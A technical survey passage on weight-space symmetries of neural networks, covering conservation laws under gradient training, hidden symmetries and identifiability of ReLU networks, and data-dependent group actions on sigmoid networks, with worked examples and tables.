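When training starts from (2, 0), Q falls from 4 to about 3.94 with a learning rate η of 0.1, and to about 3.995 with a learning rate of 0.01. For two-layer linear networks, Zhao and colleagues proved that one step changes the corresponding constant by at most η² times the squared length of the gradient. In their experiments on networks with 50 hidden units, the constant changed little compared with the size of the weights, and it stopped changing once the loss had converged.

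Stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient from a small random batch. A rescaling preserves the output on every input, so each batch gradient is at right angles to the orbit, and noise alone would not change the imbalance. But batch gradients often stay non-zero at the end of training, so the effect of finite steps keeps accumulating. If the target in the one-unit example switches at random between 0.5 and 1.5, the average of e² is at least 0.25, and with a learning rate of 0.1, Q shrinks by at least 0.25% per step on average. After 1,000 steps, less than a tenth of Q is left. Noise therefore moves this network towards the balanced weights, where the minimum is flattest.

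Weight decay adds a penalty (μ/2)(|U|² + |V|²) to the loss. Rescaling changes this penalty, so the conservation law no longer holds. The penalty shrinks every weight at the rate μ, and under gradient flow each imbalance decays as e^(−2μt). With μ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, an imbalance takes about 35,000 steps to halve. Weight decay thus slowly moves the weights toward the point on their rescaling orbit where the sum of squared weights is smallest. It does not favor any rotated version of a linear or radial network over another, because rotations preserve that sum.

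The argument also fails for training with momentum, but for a different reason. Each update combines earlier gradients, which were at right angles to the orbit where they were computed but need not be at the current point. Nurisso and colleagues make the same point about Adam, a popular optimiser. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) extends the method of counting constants to training with momentum.

### Outgoing weights that cannot change sign

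In a ReLU network with one output, the conservation law can prevent training from reaching any good solution. If a unit's imbalance |v|² − u² equals −k for some k > 0, then u² = |v|² + k is at least k. The outgoing weight u therefore can't be zero, so it can't change sign under gradient flow. This restriction doesn't apply to a unit with a positive imbalance.

With several inputs, one output and s units of negative imbalance, the weights that share the given imbalances form 2ˢ separate pieces, one for each choice of signs of those units' outgoing weights. Gradient flow cannot cross from one piece to another. Many of the pieces contain the same functions, because relabelling units turns one into another. Only the number of positive signs matters, so Nurisso and colleagues count s + 1 pieces that differ by more than relabelling. With two or more inputs and two or more outputs, there is one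 piece. With one input and one output, a positive imbalance also fixes the sign of a unit's incoming weight.

To demonstrate the obstruction, they trained two ReLU units to compute −(x₁ + x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1, which requires a negative outgoing weight. When both units had an imbalance of −0.1 and positive outgoing weights, training failed. When they changed the second unit's imbalance to +0.1, its outgoing weight changed sign and the network learned the function. The learning rate was small enough to keep the imbalances within 1% of their initial values.

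They also trained networks with nine hidden units to classify breast cancer data, with 100 random starts for each setting. The average test loss was 0.27 when all nine imbalances were positive and 0.69 when none were. A classifier that always gives both classes equal probability has a loss of 0.69. The loss was also 0.69 with 256 units of negative imbalance. If the outgoing weights of those units had random signs, many would almost certainly be positive and many negative, so fixed signs may not fully explain the high loss.

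The obstruction is unlikely in wide networks with common initialisations. Under the version of Xavier initialisation described above, a unit in a network with many inputs and one output has |v|² close to 1, while u² averages about 1/h. Negative imbalances are therefore very rare when h is large.

### Logistic networks have no constants that hold for all data

The shared logistic example has no continuous exact symmetry. That alone does not rule out a conserved quantity, but the rank of its Fisher information matrix does. The rank is 4, so the gradients of the output for different inputs span all four dimensions of weight space. The gradient of a conserved quantity would have to be at right angles to all of them, so it would have to be zero.

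Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, proved which surfaces in weight space gradient flow cannot leave, whatever the data and the loss, for two-layer networks with one output and no biases. For the logistic function and similar smooth activations, the only restrictions are the two already mentioned, that identical units stay identical and different units stay different. For tanh, units with exactly opposite weights also stay opposite, and a unit whose weights are all zero stays that way. A suitable sequence of datasets and losses could therefore steer a logistic network from any setting with distinct units to any other such setting, so no outgoing weight has a permanently fixed sign.

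Other kinds of redundancy do not restrict training in this way. A logistic unit with zero outgoing weight usually gets a non-zero one at the first step. If two units have equal incoming but different outgoing weights, their incoming weights usually become different too.

Some quantities can still stay constant when training on a particular dataset. If the shared example trains only on x = 1, ½u² − v − eᵛ stays constant for each unit. If it trains only on x = −1, ½u² + v − e⁻ᵛ does. Training on both inputs generally changes both quantities. Zhao and colleagues give a formula of this kind for sigmoid networks when each input vector has a single 1, in a different position for each vector, and zeros elsewhere. Their experiments on Q in sigmoid and tanh networks use this special case, so they do not show that these architectures have constants for general data.

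For an irreducible logistic network without an output bias, the equivalent settings usually differ only by relabelling. If we relabel the units before training, gradient flow ends at the same weights with the same relabelling. Which copy training reaches therefore depends only on how we numbered the units at the start, and all copies are equally sharp. An output bias makes sign flips possible too. Flipping a logistic unit changes the output bias by the unit's output weight u. Unlike relabelling, a flip does not preserve distances in weight space, so flipping a unit before training can change the function that training finds.

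Ordinary gradient steps also stay on the surfaces where units are identical, because those surfaces are flat. They generally leave the surfaces of constant imbalance in ReLU networks, because each step is straight and those surfaces are curved. Zhao, Luo and Zhang trained a 100-unit network in which two units started with identical weights, using new random data at every step. After 2,000 steps, the distance between the two units was still below 10⁻⁵⁰ for each of three loss functions.

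Random initialisation almost never produces identical units, but nearly identical ones can take a long time to separate. In another experiment, the researchers trained a two-unit network with six weights on four data points generated by a one-unit network. When the two units started identical, or differed by 0.00001, the network had a very low error on new inputs. For much of training it behaved like a single unit with three weights, and one unit was enough to fit this target. If the target had needed two different units, they would have had to separate first.

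## 2020 to 2026: ReLU networks have symmetries beyond rescaling

Once unnecessary units are removed, relabelling and rescaling account for all equivalent weights of almost all two-layer ReLU networks, as relabelling and sign flips do for tanh networks. ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers have further symmetries on sets of weights with positive volume, although a natural guess around 2020 was that relabelling and rescaling would be enough for these networks too.

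### Reading weights from creases

The function of a ReLU network consists of linear pieces that meet at creases, where some unit switches on or off. In a two-layer network with biases, unit j has its crease where vⱼ·x + cⱼ = 0. The ReLU version of the shared example has both creases at x = 0, so a single unit with incoming weight ln 27 could replace its two units. Giving the second unit a bias of −ln 9 moves its crease to x = 1:

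f(x) = max(0, x ln 3) + max(0, x ln 9 − ln 9)

The slope of f is 0 for negative x, 1.10 between 0 and 1, and 3.30 beyond 1. At each crease the slope rises by u|v|, here 1.10 and 2.20, and rescaling a unit does not change this product. A unit that is on to the left of its crease contributes −u|v| to the slope at the far left. That slope is 0, while 1.10, 2.20 and their sum are all nonzero, so both units are on to the right of their creases. This determines the weights up to relabelling and rescaling.

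In a deeper network, the creases of the first hidden layer are still straight, but a second-layer crease bends where it crosses a first-layer one, because a first-layer unit switches off there and stops affecting the second-layer unit's input. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proves that in almost all networks creases bend exactly where they cross creases from earlier layers. The proof assumes that every switch of a unit visibly changes the linear function. The bends then show which layer each crease belongs to, and the size of a bend gives the weight between the two units. If the creases of every two connected units cross, this determines all the hidden layers' weights and biases up to relabelling and rescaling.

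Their algorithm needs only the network's outputs. It searches along random lines for points where the slope changes, fits a plane to the crease near each point, and checks whether the crease continues along that plane far away. If so, the crease belongs to the first layer. In experiments, the algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers.

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, studied networks with one output in which no layer is wider than the one before and every hidden layer has at least two units. For each such architecture, they constructed a network that shares its function only with its relabelled and rescaled copies and possibly some degenerate networks. In this network, at least one unit in every layer is on for every input, so no crease disappears. Each first-layer crease also starts a chain of later creases,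 each bending at the one before, that is long enough to identify the layer the first crease came from. The theorem covers the networks they constructed. Others with the same architecture can have more symmetries, and Rolnick and Körding noted that a set of ReLU networks with positive volume has such additional symmetries.

### Reversing a group of units in a two-layer network

Even with one hidden layer, the slope at the far left does not always settle which way the units face. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, reversing a unit by negating its incoming weights and bias leaves a linear remainder:

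u·max(0, z) = u·max(0, −z) + uz

If the remainders of several units cancel, reversing all of them preserves the function on every input. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu (2020), in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*, give an example with two inputs, three units and outgoing weights of 1:

max(0, x) + max(0, y) + max(0, −x − y) = max(0, −x) + max(0, −y) + max(0, x + y)

The remainders are x, y and −x − y, which sum to zero.

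| Input (x, y) | Hidden activities, original | Hidden activities, reversed | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 3) | 3 |
| (2, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| (−1, −3) | (0, 0, 4) | (1, 3, 0) | 4 |

Each reversed unit is on exactly where the original was off, so no relabelling or rescaling turns one network into the other. The outputs still agree because max(0, z) = (|z| + z)/2, reversal does not change |z|, and the z terms cancel.

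Petzka and colleagues simplified two-layer networks with one output by removing units that have no effect and merging units whose inputs to the activation are positive multiples of each other. They proved that reversals are then the only symmetries besides relabelling and rescaling. At a typical point on a unit's crease, no other unit switches, so any equivalent network must have a unit with the same crease. The units of two equivalent networks can therefore be matched by their creases, and the networks can then differ only in the units' orientation and in a linear function.

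Two units with the same crease and opposite orientations need separate treatment, because together they can compute a linear function. Three such pairs can even compute zero:

max(0, x) − max(0, −x) + max(0, y) − max(0, −y) − max(0, x + y) + max(0, −x − y) = 0

None of these six units can be removed alone, and no two can be merged. Petzka and colleagues therefore combine all such linear contributions into one linear function. If a network has a spare pair of units, the pair can compensate for the remainder left by any reversal, so each of the other units can be reversed on its own.

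Without such pairs, a reversal requires a group of units for which the sum of uⱼ(vⱼ·x + cⱼ) is constant, and the output bias absorbs the constant. This equation must hold exactly, so the set of weights that satisfy it has zero volume. Ramakrishnan (2026) extended the classification to several outputs in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* and again found no further source of symmetry. Theiss and colleagues give a test that also works for two-layer networks of different widths. For each crease, the test multiplies each unit's outgoing weights by the length of the vector formed by its incoming weights and bias, then adds the results. Two networks are equivalent if these sums match and their remaining linear functions also match.

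Groups whose remainders almost cancel may matter more in practice than groups whose remainders cancel exactly. A network with one input and 20 units has over a million groups of units, and for random weights, the remainders of at least one group will usually almost cancel. Reversing that group changes the output only by a slight slope and a constant. This is much less likely with hundreds of inputs, because the remainders must cancel in every input direction at once.

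### Why later layers allow more

The second hidden layer receives the outputs of ReLU units, which are never negative. If all of a second-layer unit's incoming weights are positive and its bias is not negative, it is therefore always on and acts linearly. Suppose two such units compute 2y₁ + y₂ and y₁ + y₂ from first-layer activities y₁ and y₂, with outgoing weights 2 and −3. They contribute

2(2y₁ + y₂) − 3(y₁ + y₂) = y₁ − y₂

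Two units that compute y₁ and y₂, with outgoing weights 1 and −1, also contribute y₁ − y₂ to the output. Units with positive incoming weights are always on, so they can be mixed as in a linear network, provided that their new incoming weights are also positive. The original weights don't need special values, since both units stay always on when their positive weights change slightly.

Neither unit is redundant here, because y₁ − y₂ can be positive or negative, while a single ReLU unit's contribution always has the sign of its outgoing weight. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that whole regions of weight space have continuous symmetries beyond rescaling, even though no smaller network computes the same function. Sussmann's theorem implies that only reducible two-layer tanh networks have continuous symmetries.

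Petzka and colleagues doubted that all-positive units are common in practice. In a network they trained on handwritten digits, about half of every unit's incoming weights were negative. But a unit can also be always on for more complicated reasons.

Grigsby and colleagues, who defined hidden symmetries as those that no combination of relabelling and rescaling produces, described four other ways in which they arise:

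- A later unit is off for every input, for example because its incoming weights and bias are all negative, so small changes to them have no effect.
- Two units in successive layers are never on together, so the weight between them has no effect.
- The outputs of one layer lie in a lower-dimensional plane, and tilting a next-layer unit's hyperplane around its intersection with that plane changes nothing.
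- A later unit is off around an earlier crease and conceals it.

For example, take the network max(0, 2·max(0, x) − 2). Its first unit switches on at x = 0, but its second unit stays off until x = 1, so the function's only crease is at x = 1. The network max(0, 2·max(0, x + 0.5) − 3) computes the same function, although its first unit switches on at x = −0.5. The function stays the same for any first bias t ≥ −1 if the second bias is −2 − 2t. The output doesn't show where the first unit switches on, so no method that reads weights from creases can find t.

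### Which architectures have identifiable weights

Grigsby and colleagues also proved that if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, a set of weights with positive volume has no hidden symmetries. Their proof uses a lemma, based on Rolnick and Körding's theorem, that certain conditions on how the creases cross rule out hidden symmetries. Ramakrishnan found a two-layer counterexample to the lemma. The network has an output bias of −6 and three hidden units with outgoing weights of 1, which apply ReLU to x + y − 2, −x − 1 and −y − 1. These three expressions sum to −4, so reversing all three units and changing the output bias to −10 preserves the function. At (3, 2), for instance, the output is 3 − 6 = −3 before and 4 + 3 − 10 = −3 after. Rolnick and Körding's theorem permits this counterexample because it allows exceptions of zero volume, but the lemma allows no exceptions.

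Grillo and Montúfar have since proved, more broadly, that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of weights that are identifiable up to relabelling and rescaling. Unlike Phuong and Lampert, they did not need to exclude degenerate networks from the comparison.

These theorems show that identifiable weights exist but not how common they are. To estimate this, Grigsby and colleagues used the functional dimension, the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) defines it and shows that it varies with the weights. The functional dimension is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the function. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem implies that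 every architecture it covers reaches this maximum for some choice of weights.

Grigsby and colleagues generated 5,000 random networks for each of several architectures, using a standard initialisation with small random biases. They computed the gradient of the output at many random inputs and counted how many gradients were linearly independent. The next table gives the share of networks that reached the maximum count, for architectures whose input dimension equals the number of units in each hidden layer.

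| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Extra depth sharply reduced the share. Extra width raised it here, but it fell slightly when the researchers widened the hidden layers and kept five inputs. The sampled inputs may miss some independent directions, so the true shares could be higher. But reaching the maximum rules out only continuous hidden symmetries, so this test cannot detect isolated jumps such as the three-unit reversal.

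In some architectures, the networks below the maximum dimension clustered at dimensions about one layer width apart. Units in the last hidden layer that are always off could explain this spacing. These networks had one output, so each such unit has only one outgoing weight, and losing its incoming and outgoing weights lowers the dimension by about one width. Grigsby and colleagues doubted that always-off units were the cause, because they expected losing a unit's weights to lower the dimension by about two widths.

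### Complete descriptions of the equivalent weights

For some networks with two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar describe the fibre of almost every weight setting by explicit equations and inequalities. The first hidden layer must have at least two units and no more units than there are inputs. Apart from a set of zero volume, such a network has symmetries beyond relabelling and rescaling exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

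- Some second-layer unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is always off.
- Some second-layer unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always on.
- All second-layer units have a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, while their other incoming weights and biases are negative, so they conceal that unit's crease.

If all these signs are random and independent, the conditions imply that 53% of weight settings are identifiable when both hidden layers have two units. The share rises to 85% with five units in each and 99% with ten.

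If the second hidden layer is a single unit that conceals a crease, first-layer units can also be reversed without any coincidence among the weights. For any linear functions p and q of the input,

max(0, max(0, p) − max(0, q) − 1) = max(0, max(0, p − q) − max(0, −q) − 1)

For p = 4 and q = −2, the left side is 4 − 0 − 1 = 3 and the right side is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. A similar reversal in a two-layer network would require the remainders to cancel exactly.

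The explicit description gives an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether two such networks compute the same function, again apart from degenerate weights. Extending it to deeper networks is difficult. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar constructed networks with three hidden layers in which each pair of successive hidden layers is identifiable on its own but the whole network is not. They also cite complexity results suggesting that efficient tests may not extend much further.

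Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, characterised when two ReLU networks of any depth compute the same function, even if their depths differ. For example, max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)), which has two hidden layers, equals max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), which has one. Changing only the weights on either side of a single hidden layer cannot turn one of these networks into the other, because it leaves the number of hidden layers unchanged.

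Łukasiewicz logic allows truth values between 0 (false) and 1 (true). It defines "not x" as 1 − x and "x and y" as max(0, x + y − 1), which a ReLU unit can compute. Zhang and Bölcskei translate each network into a logical formula. A completeness theorem from logic guarantees that applying the axioms finitely many times can turn any formula into any other with the same truth values. Two non-degenerate networks therefore compute the same function for inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms can turn one network's formula into the other's. Networks with integer weights need only the basic axioms, while rational and real weights need additional ones for division and scaling.

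One of the axioms says that grouping does not matter in "x and y and z". For networks, this becomes

max(0, x + max(0, y + z − 1) − 1) = max(0, max(0, x + y − 1) + z − 1)

At x = 0.9, y = 0.8 and z = 0.6, both sides equal 0.3. At x = 2 and y = z = 0, where x is outside the permitted range, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. So some of these rewrites preserve the output only for inputs between 0 and 1, while the reversals preserve it on every input.

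## 2022 to 2023: a group action for sigmoid networks that preserves the output on one input

Every weight change that preserves the function of an irreducible logistic network is a combination of relabelling and sign flips. In the paper that introduced the equivariance test, Zhao and colleagues defined an action of the invertible h × h matrices on the weights of a sigmoid network. This action preserves the output on one chosen input x but usually changes it on other inputs. The new outgoing weights depend on x.

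### An earlier version that inverts the activation

Some of the same researchers had published a different data-dependent action in May 2022. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization*, wanted to speed up training by occasionally moving the weights to a distant point with the same loss but a larger gradient. In a linear network GLₕ allows such moves, because g and g⁻¹ cancel. To make them cancel in a non-linear network, the researchers applied g to the hidden activities instead of the incoming weights. The outgoing weights become Ug⁻¹, and the new incoming weights V′ must satisfy

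σ(V′x) = gσ(Vx)

Finding V′ requires inverting σ. In the shared example at x = 1, the activities are 0.75 and 0.9. If g halves the first activity to 0.375, the logistic function takes this value at −0.51, so V′ is (−0.51, ln 9) and U′ is (2, 1). The output is still 2 × 0.375 + 0.9 = 1.65. But if g doubles the first activity to 1.5, no V′ can produce it, because a logistic unit's activity is always below 1.

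Zhao and colleagues therefore assumed an activation that takes every real value exactly once, and suggested extending sigmoid and tanh with terms that are negligible except for very large inputs. For the logistic function, we could add e^(z−20) − e^(−z−20). An activity of 1.5 then requires an incoming weight of 19.3, where the added terms supply a third of the activity, so the activation is no longer logistic in any useful sense.

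The formula also has to recover V′ from the products V′x. This works if the inputs form a square, invertible matrix. With fewer inputs than input dimensions, the formula still preserves the loss, but it is no longer a group action because applying the identity matrix can change the weights. For example, if a unit has incoming weights (2, 5) and the only input is (1, 0), their product is 2, and applying the identity matrix gives the weights (2, 0).

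### Putting all the compensation in the outgoing weights

The later action avoids both problems. It changes the incoming weights linearly, from V to gV, and never inverts σ. Write a = σ(Vx) for the old hidden activities at x and b = σ(gVx) for the new ones. To preserve the output at x, the new outgoing weights U′ must satisfy

U′b = Ua

One solution is to multiply U by a matrix that takes b to a. We need such a matrix for every g, and the matrices must fit together so that the result is a group action. Zhao and colleagues achieve this by sending every vector of activities through the same intermediate vector, e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0). For each non-zero vector z they construct an invertible matrix R_z whose first column is z, which means that R_z takes e₁ to z. Then R_b⁻¹ takes b to e₁, and R_a takes e₁ to a. The action is

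g·(U, V, x) = (UR_aR_b⁻¹, gV, x)

The input x appears in the formula only because the new weights depend on it. It stays the same.

Many matrices have z as their first column. Zhao and colleagues use a rotation multiplied by |z|, the length of z. With two hidden units, R_z has rows (z₁, −z₂) and (z₂, z₁). With three, we can write z in spherical coordinates as |z|(cos α, sin α cos β, sin α sin β). The columns of R_z are then |z| times

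- (cos α, sin α cos β, sin α sin β),
- (−sin α, cos α cos β, cos α sin β),
- (0, −sin β, cos β).

These three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The general formula continues the pattern with h − 1 angles. Since R_z is a rotation times |z|, its inverse is its transpose divided by |z|². The main text describes the first column as the unit vector z/|z|, but the formula there and the proof in the appendix both use z. Using z/|z| would change the output at x by a factor of |b|/|a|.

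### Why it is a group action and preserves the output

The output of the new network at x is

U′σ(gVx) = UR_aR_b⁻¹b = UR_ae₁ = Ua = Uσ(Vx)

so it equals the old output. For the identity matrix, b = a, so R_aR_b⁻¹ is the identity and the weights stay the same. To check composition, apply g′ first and then g, and write b′ = σ(g′Vx) and b″ = σ(gg′Vx). The first step multiplies U by R_aR_b′⁻¹. The second starts from activities b′ and ends at b″, so it multiplies by R_b′R_b″⁻¹. The product is

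R_aR_b′⁻¹R_b′R_b″⁻¹ = R_aR_b″⁻¹

which is what gg′ gives in a single step.

The proof needs R_a and R_b to exist, so neither vector of activities may be zero. Logistic activities are always positive, so for logistic networks the action is valid for all weights, inputs and invertible matrices. Tanh activities are all zero exactly when Vx = 0, a case that Zhao and colleagues exclude. An invertible g never turns a non-zero Vx into zero, so the action never leads from a permitted case to an excluded one. The same is true for leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. The action can fail for ordinary ReLU. In the ReLU version of the shared example, multiplying V by −1 makes both activities zero at x = 1, and no outgoing weights can then restore the output of 3.30.

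The construction extends to deeper networks, with one invertible matrix for each hidden layer, as long as no hidden layer receives only zeros.

Zhao and colleagues also describe a more general framework. In the linear equivariance test, the compensating matrix π(g) depends only on g. They replace it with a matrix c(g, z) that may also depend on the vector z = Vx that the hidden units receive. The outgoing weights become Uc(g, Vx)⁻¹, and the requirements are

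- c(I, z) = I, where I is the identity matrix,
- c(gg′, z) = c(g, g′z)c(g′, z),
- σ(gz) = c(g, z)σ(z).

The first two conditions make it a group action, and the third preserves the output at x. Choosing c(g, z) = R_σ(gz)R_σ(z)⁻¹ gives the action above. If c does not depend on z, the conditions reduce to those of the linear test.

### The shared example

Take x = 1 and let g swap the two hidden units. The old activities are a = (0.75, 0.9) and the new ones are b = (0.9, 0.75). Both have squared length 1.3725. Multiplying R_a by the inverse of R_b gives the matrix with rows (0.984, −0.180) and (0.180, 0.984), a rotation by about 10 degrees. Applied to U = (1, 1), it gives

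U′ = (1.164, 0.803)

At x = 1, the new output is 1.164 × 0.9 + 0.803 × 0.75 = 1.65. At x = −1, the activities are 0.1 and 0.25, and the output is 0.116 + 0.201 = 0.317 instead of 0.35. Relabelling the units would have left U at (1, 1) and preserved both outputs. So this action differs from relabelling even when g is a permutation, which could act as an exact symmetry.

Other matrices change the function much more. In this table, diag(2, 1) is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1.

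| g | V | U | f(1) | f(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | (ln 3, ln 9) | (1, 1) | 1.65 | 0.35 |
| Swap | (ln 9, ln 3) | (1.164, 0.803) | 1.65 | 0.317 |
| diag(2, 1) | (ln 9, ln 9) | (1, 0.833) | 1.65 | 0.183 |
| ½I | (½ ln 3, ln 3) | (1.201, 1.185) | 1.65 | 0.736 |
| 10I | (10 ln 3, 10 ln 9) | (0.900, 0.750) | 1.65 | 0.00002 |
| −I | (−ln 3, −ln 9) | (5.897, 1.759) | 1.65 | 6.005 |

The row for diag(2, 1) shows that a data-dependent symmetry can turn an irreducible network into a reducible one, because the two hidden units now have the same incoming weight. An exact symmetry could not do this, because it leaves the function unchanged, and the function alone determines how many hidden units are required.

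The chosen input must also stay the same from one step to the next. Swapping twice at x = 1 restores the original weights, but swapping once at x = 1 and then once at x = −1 returns only V to its original value, (ln 3, ln 9), while U becomes (1.384, −0.289). The first swap preserves f(1) but changes f(−1) to 0.317. The second preserves this new value but changes f(1) from 1.65 to 0.778, so the two swaps together preserve neither original output. The order matters too, because applying the swap at x = −1 to the original weights gives outgoing weights of (−0.034, 1.414), whereas the swap at x = 1 gives (1.164, 0.803).

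### One of many possible compensations

After the swap, any outgoing weights with 0.9u₁ + 0.75u₂ = 1.65 preserve the output at x = 1. These weights form a line, and the matrices R_z select one point on it. Other rules select other points:

| Rule for the outgoing weights | U′ after the swap | f(1) | f(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | (1, 1) | 1.65 | 0.350 |
| R_aR_b⁻¹ | (1.164, 0.803) | 1.65 | 0.317 |
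| Unit 1 still contributes 0.75 and unit 2 still contributes 0.9 | (0.833, 1.2) | 1.65 | 0.383 |
| Smallest sum of squares | (1.082, 0.902) | 1.65 | 0.334 |

Only relabelling preserves the output on every input. In general, U′b = Ua gives one equation for each of the m outputs. Each equation involves h outgoing weights that appear in no other equation, so the valid U′ form a flat space of dimension m(h − 1).

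GLₕ can also act on logistic networks without rotations, by keeping each unit's contribution to the output constant. This action replaces R_z with the diagonal matrix whose entries are those of z, which is invertible because logistic activities are positive. The diagonal matrix takes (1, 1, …, 1) to z, as R_z takes e₁ to z, and the rest of the proof is the same.

Choosing the smallest outgoing weights that preserve the output does not give a group action, because the identity must leave the weights unchanged. If g is the identity, the activities stay the same, but this rule changes U from (1, 1) to (0.902, 1.082), the smallest weights that give the output 1.65 with those activities.

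Counting dimensions shows how much of the freedom the action captures. There are h(n + m) weights, and fixing the output at one input imposes m equations, so the fibre for that input has dimension h(n + m) − m. On an orbit of the action, the new V and the starting weights determine the new U. If h is at least n and V has full rank, g can turn V into any other matrix of full rank, so the orbit has dimension hn. The difference is

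h(n + m) − m − hn = m(h − 1)

which is the dimension of the space of valid U′ for a given V. In the shared example, the fibre is three-dimensional and each orbit is a two-dimensional surface within it.

The action can therefore turn the shared example's incoming weights into any two numbers that are not both zero, without changing f(1).

### Is R_z continuous?

Zhao and colleagues state that R_z varies continuously over all non-zero vectors z. This is true for two hidden units, as the matrix with rows (z₁, −z₂) and (z₂, z₁) shows. The published formula fails for three units when z points along the first axis, because α is then 0 and β has no definite value.

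The tanh activities (0.9, 0.001, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.001) are almost the same, but β is 0 for one and 90 degrees for the other. The second column of R_z therefore points almost along the second axis in one case and the third axis in the other. If the outgoing weights U′ are about (p, q, r) when b is (0.9, 0.001, 0), they are about (p, −r, q) when b is (0.9, 0, 0.001). A tiny change to g can therefore cause a large jump in the outgoing weights of the second and third units. The output at x does not jump, because the activities of those two units are almost 0 there, but the outputs at other inputs can.

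For most widths h, no formula for R_z can be continuous at every non-zero z. If R_z were continuous there, we could take each point z on the sphere of vectors of length 1 and subtract from the other h − 1 columns of R_z their components along z. This would leave h − 1 linearly independent directions tangent to the sphere that vary continuously with z. A sphere with such a set of directions is called parallelisable. Kervaire (1958), in *Non-Parallelizability of the n-Sphere for n > 7*, completed a proof that only the spheres of dimension 1, 3 and 7 are parallelisable. Bott and Milnor (1958), in *On the Parallelizability of the Spheres*, proved this independently, and Atiyah and Hirzebruch, in *Bott Periodicity and the Parallelizability of the Spheres*, counted four proofs by 1960.

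The unit sphere in h dimensions has dimension h − 1, so a continuous R_z exists only for h = 2, 4 and 8, and trivially for h = 1, where R_z is the number z. For h = 3, the hairy ball theorem is enough to rule it out, because nobody can comb the hair on a ball flat everywhere without a parting or a tuft. The argument uses only the first column of R_z and the fact that R_z is invertible, so it also applies to the alternative construction from Euler angles that Zhao and colleagues mention.

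For h = 4, one continuous choice has the columns

- (z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄),
- (−z₂, z₁, z₄, −z₃),
- (−z₃, −z₄, z₁, z₂),
- (−z₄, z₃, −z₂, z₁).

These come from multiplying quaternions, a four-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. The eight-dimensional case uses octonions in a similar way. The spherical formula is not continuous even for these two widths, because with three or more units it can jump where the last two activities are both zero.

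Logistic networks do not have this problem, because their activities are all positive. All the angles then lie strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, and the published formula is continuous at any width. It can still change very quickly when only the first unit is clearly active, for the same reason as in the tanh example. The rotation that turns the first axis towards z by the shortest route changes more gradually. It is continuous except where z points exactly opposite to the first axis, which cannot happen when all activities are positive.

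Neither the group law nor the preserved output depends on continuity, so the theorem about the action survives. But for tanh networks of most widths, one cannot regard the action as a smooth deformation of the weights for all g. The cause is the decision to route everything through e₁. A different compensation works for tanh at every width. Let D_z be the diagonal matrix with entries tanh(zᵢ)/zᵢ, or 1 where zᵢ = 0, and set

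U′ = UD_Vx g⁻¹D_gVx⁻¹

Since D_z takes z to tanh(z), the new output at x is UD_Vx g⁻¹gVx = U tanh(Vx), which is the original output. When we apply two matrices in turn, the factors cancel as before, so this is a group action. It is continuous and also valid when Vx = 0. If g is a permutation or a sign flip, D_gVx equals gD_Vx g⁻¹ and the formula reduces to the exact symmetry U′ = Ug⁻¹. Data-dependent actions can therefore include the exact symmetries of tanh networks, although the one built from R_z does not.

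### How much the function can change elsewhere

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the old and new functions generally differ away from x, but they bound how steep the new function can be. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than Ld. Let η be such a constant for σ, and let ‖M‖ be the largest factor by which a matrix M can stretch a vector. The original network then has the Lipschitz constant η‖U‖‖V‖, and the new one has

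η‖U‖‖V‖ · ‖g‖ · |a|/|b|

The proof gets its bound by multiplying together the largest factors by which each step of the new network can stretch a difference between two inputs. The rotations help because R_a multiplies the length of every vector by exactly |a| and R_b⁻¹ divides it by exactly |b|. The bound can rise, but it falls when |b| is larger than ‖g‖|a|.

For the logistic function, η is ¼, and the original bound in the shared example is 0.87. The next table compares the bound with each network's steepest slope, which is at x = 0.

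| g | ‖g‖·\|a\|/\|b\| | Bound | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Swap | 1 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| diag(2, 1) | 1.84 | 1.60 | 1.01 |
| ½I | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 10I | 8.28 | 7.19 | 6.59 |
| −I | 4.35 | 3.78 | 2.59 |

With g = 10I, the network is close to a step function. If g shrinks V towards zero instead, the network approaches the constant function 1.65. The bound tracks this change in steepness well. It also lets us limit the difference between the two functions, because they agree at x. At any other input, they differ by at most the sum of their Lipschitz constants times the distance from x. For the swap, this limit is 3.5 at the input −1, and the actual difference is 0.03. For −I, the limit is 9.3 and the actual difference is 5.7. The guarantee is therefore useful only for inputs close to x.

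Zhao and colleagues say that the action does not significantly disrupt the distribution of the data inside the network. That may be true for matrices close to the identity, but it can't be true for all of GLₕ. With g = 10I, for example, the hidden activities at x = −1 fall from 0.25 and 0.1 to almost zero.

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues also found that the preserved output is specific to the chosen input. They trained a neural network to find weight changes in a sigmoid network that offset each other on a single input. It could change the incoming weight of one unit and the outgoing weight of another. These weights moved by a median of 12%, but the resulting changes in the two units' contributions almost cancelled. On new inputs, the same weight changes affected the output far more.

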